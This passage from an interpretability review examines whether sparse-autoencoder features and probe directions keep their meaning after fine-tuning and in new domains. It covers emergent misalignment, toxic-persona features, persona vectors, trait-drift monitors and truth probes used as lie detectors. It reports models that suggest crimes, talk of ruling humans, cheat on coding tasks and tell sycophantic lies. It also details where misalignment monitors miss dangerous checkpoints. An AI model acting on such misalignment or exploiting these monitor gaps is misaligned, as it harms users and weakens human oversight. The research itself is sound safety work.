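The usual argument for pure reuse also relies on too easy a test, which is whether the old features can express the new activations. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, and the SAE has 65,536 directions, so with enough features it can normally construct any activation. The test is informative only if it measures how few features are needed. For ordinary activations, 100 features work reasonably well, but the 64 most relevant features captured about a quarter of the refusal direction.

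The answer may also depend on the type of training. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen base models on the same mathematics data in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions, produced many features that appeared specific to the new model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, produced few such features and mostly changed the weight of shared ones. But the researchers trained their crosscoders with the original penalty and classified features by the length of their directions, the method that Minder and colleagues found unreliable. The counts of new features are therefore probably inaccurate, though the difference between the two kinds of training may still be real, since both went through the same procedure.

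Shi and colleagues also amplified 50 features in one base model and 16 in the other, and the models solved 13% to 56% of the problems they had previously got wrong. They take this as a sign that the base models already had the relevant abilities. The evidence is not strong, because the test used only problems the base model had failed, so amplifying features could not make the results worse. Several of the benchmarks are also multiple-choice, and guessing among four or five options gives 20 to 25% correct answers. Some of the gains are well above that, but interpreting the smaller ones requires a comparison with randomly chosen features.

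Most features seem to survive chat training with a similar direction, and much of what looks new is an old concept in a new context. The evidence is too narrow to show that chat training adds nothing, since it comes mainly from one layer of one small model and from work on refusal. Directions for other properties, such as truth, may not carry over in the same way.

If an old feature fires in new contexts, its label can be wrong, regardless of the dispute over whether the result counts as a new concept.

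### Labels and the chat template

The chat template adds markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and ordinary web text does not contain them. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the chat-only features in their BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on these markers, and that two thirds of the features have at least a third of their firings there. Much of the change in behaviour also depends on the activations at these markers. When they used the chat model's activations at the markers and the base model's everywhere else, the predictions were as close to the chat model's as those obtained with the best half of the chat-specific features, or slightly closer.

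Labels borrowed from the base model have the least support at the last marker before the answer, where many people would want to use them. That marker is a natural place to read off whether the model is about to refuse, and Galichin and colleagues took their measurements there. But an SAE trained on web text with a base model had practically no examples of such a position in its training data, and the language model that wrote the labels was given practically none either.

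None of these experiments graded a base model's feature labels on its chat version. The reconstruction figures don't measure whether those labels still fit, and the intersection ratio measures it only indirectly. Minder and colleagues graded new labels, written for their crosscoder's features. They made the grading harder than usual by including passages that were similar in meaning to the activating ones but did not activate the feature. The same procedure would work for the base model's labels, with chat-model activations and passages in the chat template. Writing new labels instead would cost little, about 13 dollars for all 65,536 features of one SAE at the rate Paulo and colleagues calculated.

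## What does further fine-tuning change, and can older features reveal it?

Chat models are usually trained further, as companies fine-tune them on their own data and developers keep adding safety training. These updates often leave raw activations looking nearly the same but change the values of SAE features a good deal. Even so, several research groups have used features and directions fixed before fine-tuning to work out what the fine-tuning did, so at least some of them must have kept their meaning.

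### Four kinds of training data, one SAE

Chopra's experiment on logical inference was one of four. All four started from the chat version of Gemma 3 1B and used SAEs from Gemma Scope 2 that were trained on that same version, so differences between the base and chat models do not affect the results.

Chopra trained a fresh copy of the model on each dataset, updating all its weights. Chopra used 2,000 examples each from MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests), and 50 examples of calls to software tools. Chopra ran held-out texts from each dataset through the original model and the copy trained on that dataset, using 100 texts for the larger datasets and 13 for tool use, and compared the results token by token. The SAE stayed frozen throughout.

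| Training data | Activation similarity, layer 7 | Activation similarity, layer 22 | Feature similarity, layer 7 | Feature similarity, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool use | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

All figures are cosine similarities at the end of training, and the feature similarities come from the largest SAE, which has 262,144 features. With every dataset, the features of layer 22, near the end of the model's 26 layers, changed more than those of layer 7.

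Much of the change came early. Feature similarity at layer 22 fell to 0.762 after the first 400 WildJailbreak examples, and only to 0.707 after the remaining 1,600. With MultiNLI, it fell to 0.740 after 400 examples and was still falling at the end. A short fine-tuning run can evidently change feature values about as much as a longer one.

### How much is due to the firing threshold?

Cosine similarities near 1 can hide sizeable distances, which explains part of the contrast between activations and features. Two activations of equal length with a similarity of 0.960 are 28% of that length apart, and at 0.996 the distance is 9%. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI therefore moved the activations at layer 22 quite far, even though their similarity of 0.960 looks like almost no change.

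The SAE's threshold can add to the difference, because a feature that drops just below it is set to zero. Suppose ten features each have the value 1.00 and a threshold of 0.90, and fine-tuning lowers three of the values to 0.89. The cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned values is 0.999 before the threshold is applied and 0.84 afterwards, when the three lowered values become zero. Comparing the values after the threshold would suggest a large change, even though the three features changed only slightly.

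Chopra's figures do not show how many values lay this close to their thresholds, but they do suggest that the threshold does not simply magnify the size of the movement. At layer 22, the tool-use data moved the activations slightly further than the safety data did (0.976 against 0.980, where lower numbers mean more change), but it changed the features much less (0.873 against 0.707). The two copies were tested on different texts, so the comparison is loose, but it indicates that the change in features depends on the direction in which activations move, or on the text, as well as on the distance.

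A more direct check would compare the values the SAE calculates before applying the threshold. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) does this in one version of a method that stops a model from forgetting old tasks while it learns new ones. That version stores activations from earlier tasks and penalises later changes in these pre-threshold values. The same comparison on Chopra's models would remove the artificial jumps.

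It would also help to know how far below the threshold each silent feature has fallen. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) examine this in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. They add an adjective to a noun, such as "yellow" to "shovel", and record which of the noun's features go silent. They then separate the silent features whose value before the threshold is near zero from those whose value is strongly negative. A strongly negative value suggests that the model is suppressing the feature. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, but adding an adjective changes the set of active features much more than it changes people's judgement of the concept. It is therefore normal for some features to go silent even without fine-tuning.

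Galichin and colleagues' comparison also lacked a baseline of random movements of the same size, which would be useful. Until someone runs these controls, 0.557 is best read as a measure of how much the SAE's output changed. The change in what its features respond to could be much smaller.

### Which features flip?

Chopra also tried to identify the features that fine-tuning disturbs most. For every token of the test texts, Chopra subtracted the original activation from the fine-tuned one, then subtracted the average of these differences from each. Chopra then used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the remaining differences vary most, and kept enough of them to account for 90% of the variation, up to 50.

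To measure how each direction affects the features, Chopra next pushed 500 original activations along it by one standard deviation of the change that fine-tuning had caused, and counted how many features flipped on or off. A direction counted as an outlier if it caused more flips than the average for all directions by over 1.5 standard deviations. If none qualified, Chopra used the five with the most flips. For each outlier, Chopra listed the ten features that flipped most often, with their existing labels from Neuronpedia. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted the labels into seven groups, such as safety, code, reasoning and "collateral", a group for content with no apparent use to an assistant.

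At layer 7, the leading direction explained 68% to 89% of the variation, depending on the dataset. At layer 22, it explained only 17% to 33%. Early layers therefore seem to change mainly along one direction, and later layers along many.

Chopra concludes that safety training, unlike the other kinds, mostly affects early layers. For WildJailbreak, Chopra lists 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, a ratio of 3, while no other dataset had a ratio above 1. But the list contains exactly ten features per outlier direction rather than every feature that flipped, so the ratio only reflects three outlier directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

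Even the number three may result from the selection rule. The leading direction for the safety data at layer 7 explains 89.3% of the variation, so it probably took very few directions to reach 90%. If there were three, none could have qualified as an outlier, because no number in a set of three can be more than about 1.4 standard deviations above the set's average. The fallback rule would then have selected all three. Feature similarity, which doesn't depend on this rule, shows no special profile for safety training, which changed layer 22 much more than layer 7, as training on the other datasets did.

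The finding that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features has more support, though the numbers are small. Code accounted for four of the ten listed features at layer 22 after training on MultiNLI, and five of the twenty after GSM8K, although neither dataset involves programming. At layer 7, half of the ten listed features for GSM8K were collateral. But there is no baseline showing each group's share in a random sample of features. GPT-5.4-mini was instructed to choose "collateral" whenever a feature seemed unrelated to anything an assistant does, and a dictionary of 262,144 features surely contains many like that. Some of the apparent disturbance also depended on SAE size. For tool use at layer 22, the collateral share fell from 42.5% with the smallest SAE to 12% with the largest.

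Such side effects could arise because the same weights serve many tasks. Ning and colleagues found that protecting the weights important for one task constrained the features of other tasks nearly as strongly as that task's own. Changing weights for one task should therefore also change the features of others.

None of the ten features listed at layer 22 after safety training had a label about safety. One possible reason is that Chopra's analysis subtracts the average change before looking for directions. If safety training shifted every token slightly towards refusal, this step would remove that shift. The studies that successfully used older features to detect a change in behaviour measured the average shift instead of subtracting it.

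### A feature for toxic characters

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested crimes to people who needed money and talked about ruling over humans. This behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features to look for an explanation of emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained the SAE on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it unchanged to the chat version, before and after fine-tuning on datasets of bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. Each dataset had about 6,000 examples.

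The researchers calculated each feature's average value on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and took the 1,000 features whose averages had risen most. They amplified each of these in the original chat model to see which made it misaligned, and selected ten. They called the one with the greatest effect the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original model answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The increase in its average value also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

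The researchers selected the feature after the fine-tuning but did not base its name on the fine-tuned models. In the base model, the texts that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. In the original chat model, it fired on jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. It distinguished these role-play jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93.

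A search through so many features is likely to find some that track misalignment in the models used for the search. Results that played no part in the selection are more convincing. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions and found that the feature's activation rose when only 5% of the data was bad. Misaligned answers did not appear in their tests until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's activation also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

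When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, the model sometimes became incoherent and gave a few answers that counted as misaligned, but the toxic persona feature's activation hardly rose. The feature therefore seems more likely to represent a kind of character than bad output in general.

Amplifying the feature in the original model, before any fine-tuning, made the model better at predicting the bad advice in the training data and worse at predicting most of the good advice. Training on bad advice therefore rewards the model for activating a feature it already has, which may explain the increase.

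Further training on about 140 examples of correct health advice reduced misaligned answers from the insecure-code model to 0.5%, but the toxic persona feature did not return to its original level. Some misalignment may have remained that the test did not detect, or the feature's level may have shifted without affecting behaviour.

### Do the labels help to find the cause?

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and, separately, on good advice about the same subject. They then subtracted the average feature values of the model trained on good advice from those of the model trained on harmful advice. This cancels out any feature that rises simply because the model was trained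 on more medical text, a control that Chopra's experiment lacks.

Most of the 200 features that rose or fell the most had no obvious connection to alignment. Many concerned the structure of prompts and conversations, or particular tokens. But in all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. The feature labels came from Neuronpedia where available, and otherwise from a language model.

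The researchers used these labels to choose about 30 features per model and tested their effects by steering. About 20% of the chosen features made an aligned model misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature for harmful jailbreak characters produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. The researchers also tested 50 random features in each of three models, drawn from the same 200 that had shifted most. Features chosen by label produced an average misalignment rate of 2.2% to 4.6%, depending on the model, compared with 0.2% or less for the random ones.

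This is some of the best evidence that old labels remain useful. Both groups of features had shifted a lot, and how far a feature had shifted did not predict how well it worked for steering, so the difference between the groups came from their labels.

The effect also appeared in the misaligned models, though less consistently. Suppressing one feature in Gemma 2 9B brought its misalignment rate close to 1% after training on any of the three subjects. But in both Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, suppressing the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not remove it across all three subjects. So a label that correctly describes what a feature does when amplified can still fail to identify the cause of a particular model's behaviour.

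### Persona vectors

Researchers can do this kind of monitoring without an SAE if they know in advance which trait they want to follow. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. To find a vector for "evil", they prompt a model to be evil and then to be harmless, and have another model grade the answers. They keep the answers that are coherent and show the intended trait, then take the difference between the average activations for the evil and harmless answers. Researchers can use this vector to steer a model or to measure how far fine-tuning moves the activations along it.

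Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested how early persona vectors form and how long they last. They computed vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behaviour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. The earliest usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished chat model towards the same traits.

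The direction changed considerably during pretraining, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end. The early vectors can still steer the model because a vector with a similarity of 0.3 has 30% of its length along the final direction, and a strong enough push can produce the behaviour. Successful steering therefore shows that an old direction is still related to the trait, but not that it is still the best direction for detecting it.

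### Trait directions as an alarm during fine-tuning

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, monitored four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for misalignment during fine-tuning. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that express it and five that contradict it, and combined them with 30 questions. The difference between the average activations under the two sets of instructions gave the trait's direction. They computed all seven directions from the model before fine-tuning and kept them fixed afterwards.

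Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations at the last token before the answer. If x̄₀ is that average before training, x̄ₖ the average at checkpoint k, and d the direction of a trait, then the drift along the trait is

drift = (x̄ₖ − x̄₀) · d / ‖x̄₀‖

Seven such numbers describe each checkpoint. For each language model, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these numbers. They used four training datasets for fitting and three others for testing. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, which was true of 217 of the 468 test checkpoints.

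| Information given to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along the seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Values of 256 SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |

The monitor's accuracy depended on the choice of traits. Seven directions for unrelated concepts such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. A further experiment trained models on the same prompts about extreme sports, with either dangerous or sensible answers. In two of the models, training on the sensible answers moved the activations 65% to 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones. The monitor nevertheless raised false alarms on only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones, so it was detecting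 more than the fact that the model had changed.

The SAE's poor result is weak evidence about large SAEs with labelled features. This SAE had only 256 features, far fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 numbers in each activation, while the one used by Wang and colleagues had 2.1 million. The researchers trained it in a few seconds on a small sample and didn't label its features. Each prediction model also had 256 inputs but only 156 checkpoints to learn from, so it could easily pick up accidental patterns.

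Nghiem and colleagues also put the SAE at a disadvantage by averaging the activations over all 115 prompts before passing them through it. If a feature fires strongly on five prompts but its pre-activation value is well below zero on the other 110, the average can fall below zero, and the feature appears silent. Averaging first makes no difference for a fixed direction, because the score of an average is the average of the scores. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the feature values for each token before averaging.

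Part of the trait directions' advantage also came from the prediction method. In the table, the trait directions' figures come from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, while the SAE's come from a linear method. With the same linear method, the trait directions missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 21.1% of safe ones, which is still better than the SAE, but by a smaller margin.

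The monitor raised the alarm before misaligned answers passed 6% in only four of the 24 test runs that became dangerous. It did so at the same checkpoint in sixteen runs and later in four. Its main advantage is therefore that it takes fewer resources than generating and grading answers at every checkpoint. It also must be fitted on examples of harmful fine-tuning. Without the harmful-advice datasets and the extreme-sports data in the fitting stage, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints.

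The results do not establish that each direction still matches its name. A prediction model can use the "corrigibility" score in whatever way fits the data, and there was almost no agreement between language models on which traits were most useful. Nghiem and colleagues therefore treat the seven directions as a joint coordinate system rather than as seven separate detectors. The main pattern of drift, however, which accounted for 78.6% of the variation, gives the names some indirect support. It combined lower harmlessness and helpfulness with higher power-seeking, roughly as one would expect from harmful training.

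### Changed behaviour or changed meaning?

Chopra's results and those on misalignment are compatible, because a feature's values can change for two different reasons. The feature may respond to something new, or the model may do more of what the feature always responded to.

The overall firing rate of a feature depends on both:

P(fires) = P(fires | concept) × P(concept) + P(fires | no concept) × P(no concept)

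Here "concept" means that the model is doing what the label describes, such as playing a malicious character. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of malicious answers and on 1% of others, and the model gives malicious answers 1% of the time. Two very different changes then lead to almost the same overall rate:

| | Malicious answers | Fires on malicious answers | Fires on other answers | Overall firing rate |
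|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1% | 90% | 1% | 1.9% |
| Behaviour changes | 30% | 90% | 1% | 27.7% |
| Meaning changes | 1% | 90% | 27% | 27.6% |

In the second row, the feature fires about fifteen times as often as before, and its label is just as accurate. In the third, nearly all its firings are wrong. Feature similarity and the overlap between the features active before and after fine-tuning would fall in both cases. An average increase like the one Wang and colleagues measured can't distinguish the two cases either without further evidence about what the feature responds to.

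Comparing a feature's firings on the same texts before and after fine-tuning is not enough to show whether a new firing is an error, because that depends on what the feature is used to monitor. One of the 44 test prompts in Wang and colleagues' experiment is "hey I feel bored". If the toxic persona feature fires on this prompt only after fine-tuning, the firing looks like a mistake. But if the model is about to give a malicious answer, the feature may correctly reflect the model's state. The firing would then be a false alarm in a monitor for harmful user requests, but correct in a monitor for misaligned models.

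A test has to hold the concept fixed while the model changes. The simplest test uses complete texts that clearly do or don't contain the concept, such as speeches by villains and comparable speeches by ordinary people. Researchers would run both groups through the old and new models and compare how often the feature fires within each group. If it fires on fewer of the villains' speeches in the new model, it has lost part of its meaning.

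If the feature fired more often on ordinary speeches, the result would be ambiguous, because the misaligned model might be in a malicious state whatever the input. To resolve this, researchers can sample many answers to the same prompts from the fine-tuned model and sort them by behaviour. Vetter and colleagues' models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, so a large sample would include many aligned and misaligned answers. If the feature fires mainly on the misaligned ones, it still tracks the concept. If its firing has risen equally on both kinds, its score has shifted or it has begun to respond to something else. Steering with the feature before and after fine-tuning would test whether its effect on the output has survived.

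Existing studies cover parts of this test. Wang and colleagues established what their feature responded to before the harmful fine-tuning and how it affected behaviour afterwards. Chopra used the old labels to describe the flipped features but did not check whether the labels still applied.

Some individual features do seem to lose their meaning under heavier training. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models for five rounds on text generated by the previous round's model, and trained a parallel series on real text as a control. Frozen SAEs fitted the activations worse with every round, and in Gemma 2 2B the fit worsened most in the late layer. Training the SAEs a little further on the new activations largely restored the reconstruction.

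In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, this repair did not restore the usefulness of individual features. Probes that could use all the features detected concepts about as well as in the control series, but probes limited to the best one, two or five features did worse because the information was spread across more features.

Gupte and colleagues use a simplified, linear SAE to explain how this can happen. Suppose two features have the values (1, 0) for medical texts and (0, 1) for legal texts, so the first feature deserves the label "medical". Their values then change to (0.71, 0.71) for medical texts and (0.71, −0.71) for legal texts. Together, the two features still separate the subjects perfectly, and the SAE can rebuild the activations just as well with adjusted directions. But the first feature now has the same value for both subjects, so the label "medical" no longer describes it.

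Gemma 2 2B showed no lasting loss of this kind after the SAE's extra training. The rounds of training on generated text also damaged the models far more than ordinary fine-tuning should. By the fifth round, Pythia's perplexity, a measure of its error on real text, was 2.13 times the control's. The persona results, in contrast, come from short, narrow fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues expect that studying longer training may require other tools, such as crosscoders.

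## Does a direction mean the same thing in a new domain?

A direction in an unchanged model can stop matching its name when the text is different. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) gave an early example in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied a language model that Google released in 2018. They looked at the sentences that activated individual neurons most strongly in several datasets. For neuron 221, the top sentences looked like song titles in one dataset, described dated events in another, and had something else in common in a third. The average neuron showed about 2.5 such patterns. Directions that combine many neurons also showed different patterns in different datasets.

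This happens partly because every dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a topic, so a person who reads them will find a theme even if the direction has no simple meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish directions whose meaning holds everywhere from those whose meaning holds only within one dataset or one small region of it.

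Truthfulness is the best-studied test of whether a direction means the same thing in a new domain. Researchers disagree about whether any single direction separates true from false statements in every domain. Such a direction could serve as a general lie detector.

### Two answers about truth

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that each task has its own truth direction. They tested Qwen2.5 7B on seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe to predict, from the activation at the end of the model's answer, whether the answer was correct. Probes trained on general knowledge datasets worked fairly well on one another's questions, but most other transfers failed, including most of those to or from biology and mathematics.

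Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 numbers in each activation. For most pairs of tasks, the numbers the two probes used overlapped by less than 15%. This low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because sparse training keeps some numbers and drops others almost arbitrarily when they carry similar information.

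*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the opposite conclusion. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical elements. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes carried over to statements joined by "and" or "or", and to question answering. Transfer to negated statements depended on the model. It failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, worked on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and worked on all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. But these logical tests counted any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, as a success, and a monitor needs a much higher AUROC than that.

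The two groups also measured different things. Azizian and colleagues predicted whether the model's own answer was right. When a model gets a mathematics problem wrong, it often has no correct answer to compare its own with, so their probes had to detect something like uncertainty. Bao and colleagues mostly tested whether the model recognises a given statement as true, which it can often check against stored information.

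Even for given statements, transfer depends on how hard the statements are to check. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". At a late layer, the probe also worked on negated statements and pairs of facts, but not on statements that required counting how many of five cities are in a given country. A probe trained on two-city counts reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city statements. One trained on the five-city statements themselves reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the other probes missed.

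### When a truth probe is exactly wrong

The choice of layer can reverse a probe's results. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on simple city statements. Between layers 4 and 10, it separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly, but its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that it ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones.

This would happen if the direction tracked whether the city and the country belong together:

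| Statement | City and country match? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | No | Yes |

Statements with a match are the true ones when there is no negation and the false ones when there is. Someone who looked only at the first two rows could reasonably label the direction "truth", and nothing in the training data would show the mistake. In later layers, a direction that tracks truth with or without negation accounts for more of the difference between true and false statements, and the probe transfers well.

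### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results by testing many kinds of truth in one large model, the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B. They built a dataset for each of five kinds:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
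| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical | A judgement that a described action is or is not wrong |

The ethical dataset had 4,000 examples and the others about 1,200 each. To keep probes from relying on the word "not", the researchers created false statements in several ways, such as changing a number or swapping in the wrong name.

They also tested two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a short biography of an expert who stated an answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer, which happened 8.5% of the time. They paired each lie with a case that had the same question and biography, but in which the expert agreed with the model's original answer.

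For expectation-inverted lying, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and supplied either a true or a false statement as its reply. They counted the true statements as lies because the user expects falsehoods here.

The probes used activations from layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the reply. Each had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data, but transfer varied widely:

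| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any one of the five kinds of truth | Either kind of lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |

Yet a single probe trained on all the data did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that some of a model's truth directions work in every domain they tested, some in a few, and some in only one, and that a probe trained on a single dataset picks up a mixture of them.

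To isolate the general directions, the researchers trained a probe on data from all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this several times. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider-trading cases, which came from an existing test in which a model lies about an illegal trade. After removing the shared directions, the researchers could still find directions that worked well in one domain but performed close to chance in the others. They also erased the information that identified truth in one domain at a time. Probes for other domains still worked on their own data, but some no longer worked on other domains they had previously handled well.

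### Sycophancy and chat training

The earlier comparisons of base and chat models mostly concerned refusal, but Ying and colleagues also compared how the two represent truth. In the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. Chat training seems to have made the models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods.

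The comparison shows that ordinary falsehood and sycophancy have less in common after chat training. Developers who check a lie detector on factual statements will therefore learn even less about sycophancy in a chat model than in a base model, where 0.74 was already weak. The researchers trained new probes for each version, so the comparison does not show how a base model's probe would perform in the chat model.

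In two Qwen models, the same effect appeared only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more strongly, so its size depends partly on the probe's training. Ying and colleagues suggest that the separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they did not test whether reversing it reduces sycophancy. The separation could just as well be a side effect of whatever makes chat models agree with users.

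### A better way to compare directions

Ordinary cosine similarity was a poor guide to which probes transfer. It weights every dimension of the activations equally, although the activations may hardly vary along most of them. In Llama 3.3 70B, each activation has 8,192 numbers, but Ying and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 dimensions account for most of the variation in their data. A probe's weights on the remaining dimensions barely affect its scores but can largely determine the cosine.

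Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each dimension by how much the test data vary along it. For two probe directions a and b, it is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each number in the activations varies and how the numbers vary together. If the numbers all have the same variance and are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine.

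Take activations with two unrelated numbers, one with a variance of 100 and the other with a variance of 0.01, and two probes with the weights (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine similarity is

(1 × 1 + 5 × (−5)) / (√26 × √26) = −24 / 26 ≈ −0.92

so they appear to point in nearly opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

(100 × 1 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 × (−5)) / (100 × 1² + 0.01 × 5²) = 99.75 / 100.25 ≈ 0.995

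The second result describes the probes' behaviour better. The first number typically varies by about 10 and the second by about 0.1, so even with a weight of 5, the second number changes the score by only about 0.5. The two probes therefore give almost the same score to every text. The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Two probes can also have a high ordinary cosine but rank texts in nearly opposite order. For example, the probes (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but if the variances of the two coordinates are 0.01 and 100, their Mahalanobis cosine is −0.98.

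Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, compared each probe with one trained on the test domain. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), and the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In other models, at other layers and for other concepts such as gender, the Mahalanobis cosine's R² was always at least 0.93, while the ordinary cosine's fell as low as 0.06.

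They also worked out why the fit is so close. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation within each group. If the scores are normally distributed, the two groups are equally large, and the test domain's own probe separates them very well, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

Mahalanobis cosine ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both quantities rise with s and level off in a similar way:

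| Gap s | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

AUROC rises almost linearly with the Mahalanobis cosine (AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 × the Mahalanobis cosine). This close fit is mostly a mathematical property of linear probes, so we can learn little from it about truth in particular.

The Mahalanobis cosine is also of limited use for predicting how well a probe will work in a new domain, because calculating it requires a second probe trained on labelled examples from that domain. Anyone who has such examples can test the old probe on them directly. The measure works less well for directions found by subtracting averages, the method many researchers use for harmfulness and refusal. Its R² on the truth data fell to 0.79 for these directions. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used directions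 of this kind to detect lies and found an R² of 0.67 for the Mahalanobis cosine and 0.41 for the ordinary cosine.

These results weaken the geometric part of Azizian and colleagues' argument. The low similarities they report are ordinary cosine similarities, which correlated only moderately with transfer in their own data (r = 0.59). Two probes can be nearly orthogonal by that measure and still rank answers similarly. The poor transfer does not depend on the similarity measure, so it still needs an explanation.

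### Why failed transfer does not rule out a shared direction

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may include more than the concept in its name. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first tracks whether a reply is true, and the second tracks whether it follows instructions. In the training data, true replies also follow instructions, and false ones don't:

| | True reply | False reply |
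|---|---|---|
| Training domain | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) |
| New domain, where the user asks for false answers | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) |

Subtracting the training averages gives the direction (2, 6), which depends mainly on instruction-following. In the new domain, true replies score 2 × 1 + 6 × (−3) = −16 and false ones score 16, so the AUROC is 0. The direction (1, 0) still separates true from false replies perfectly in both domains. The failed transfer shows only that training on the first domain did not produce this direction. Averaging over both domains does produce it, because the second number cancels out.

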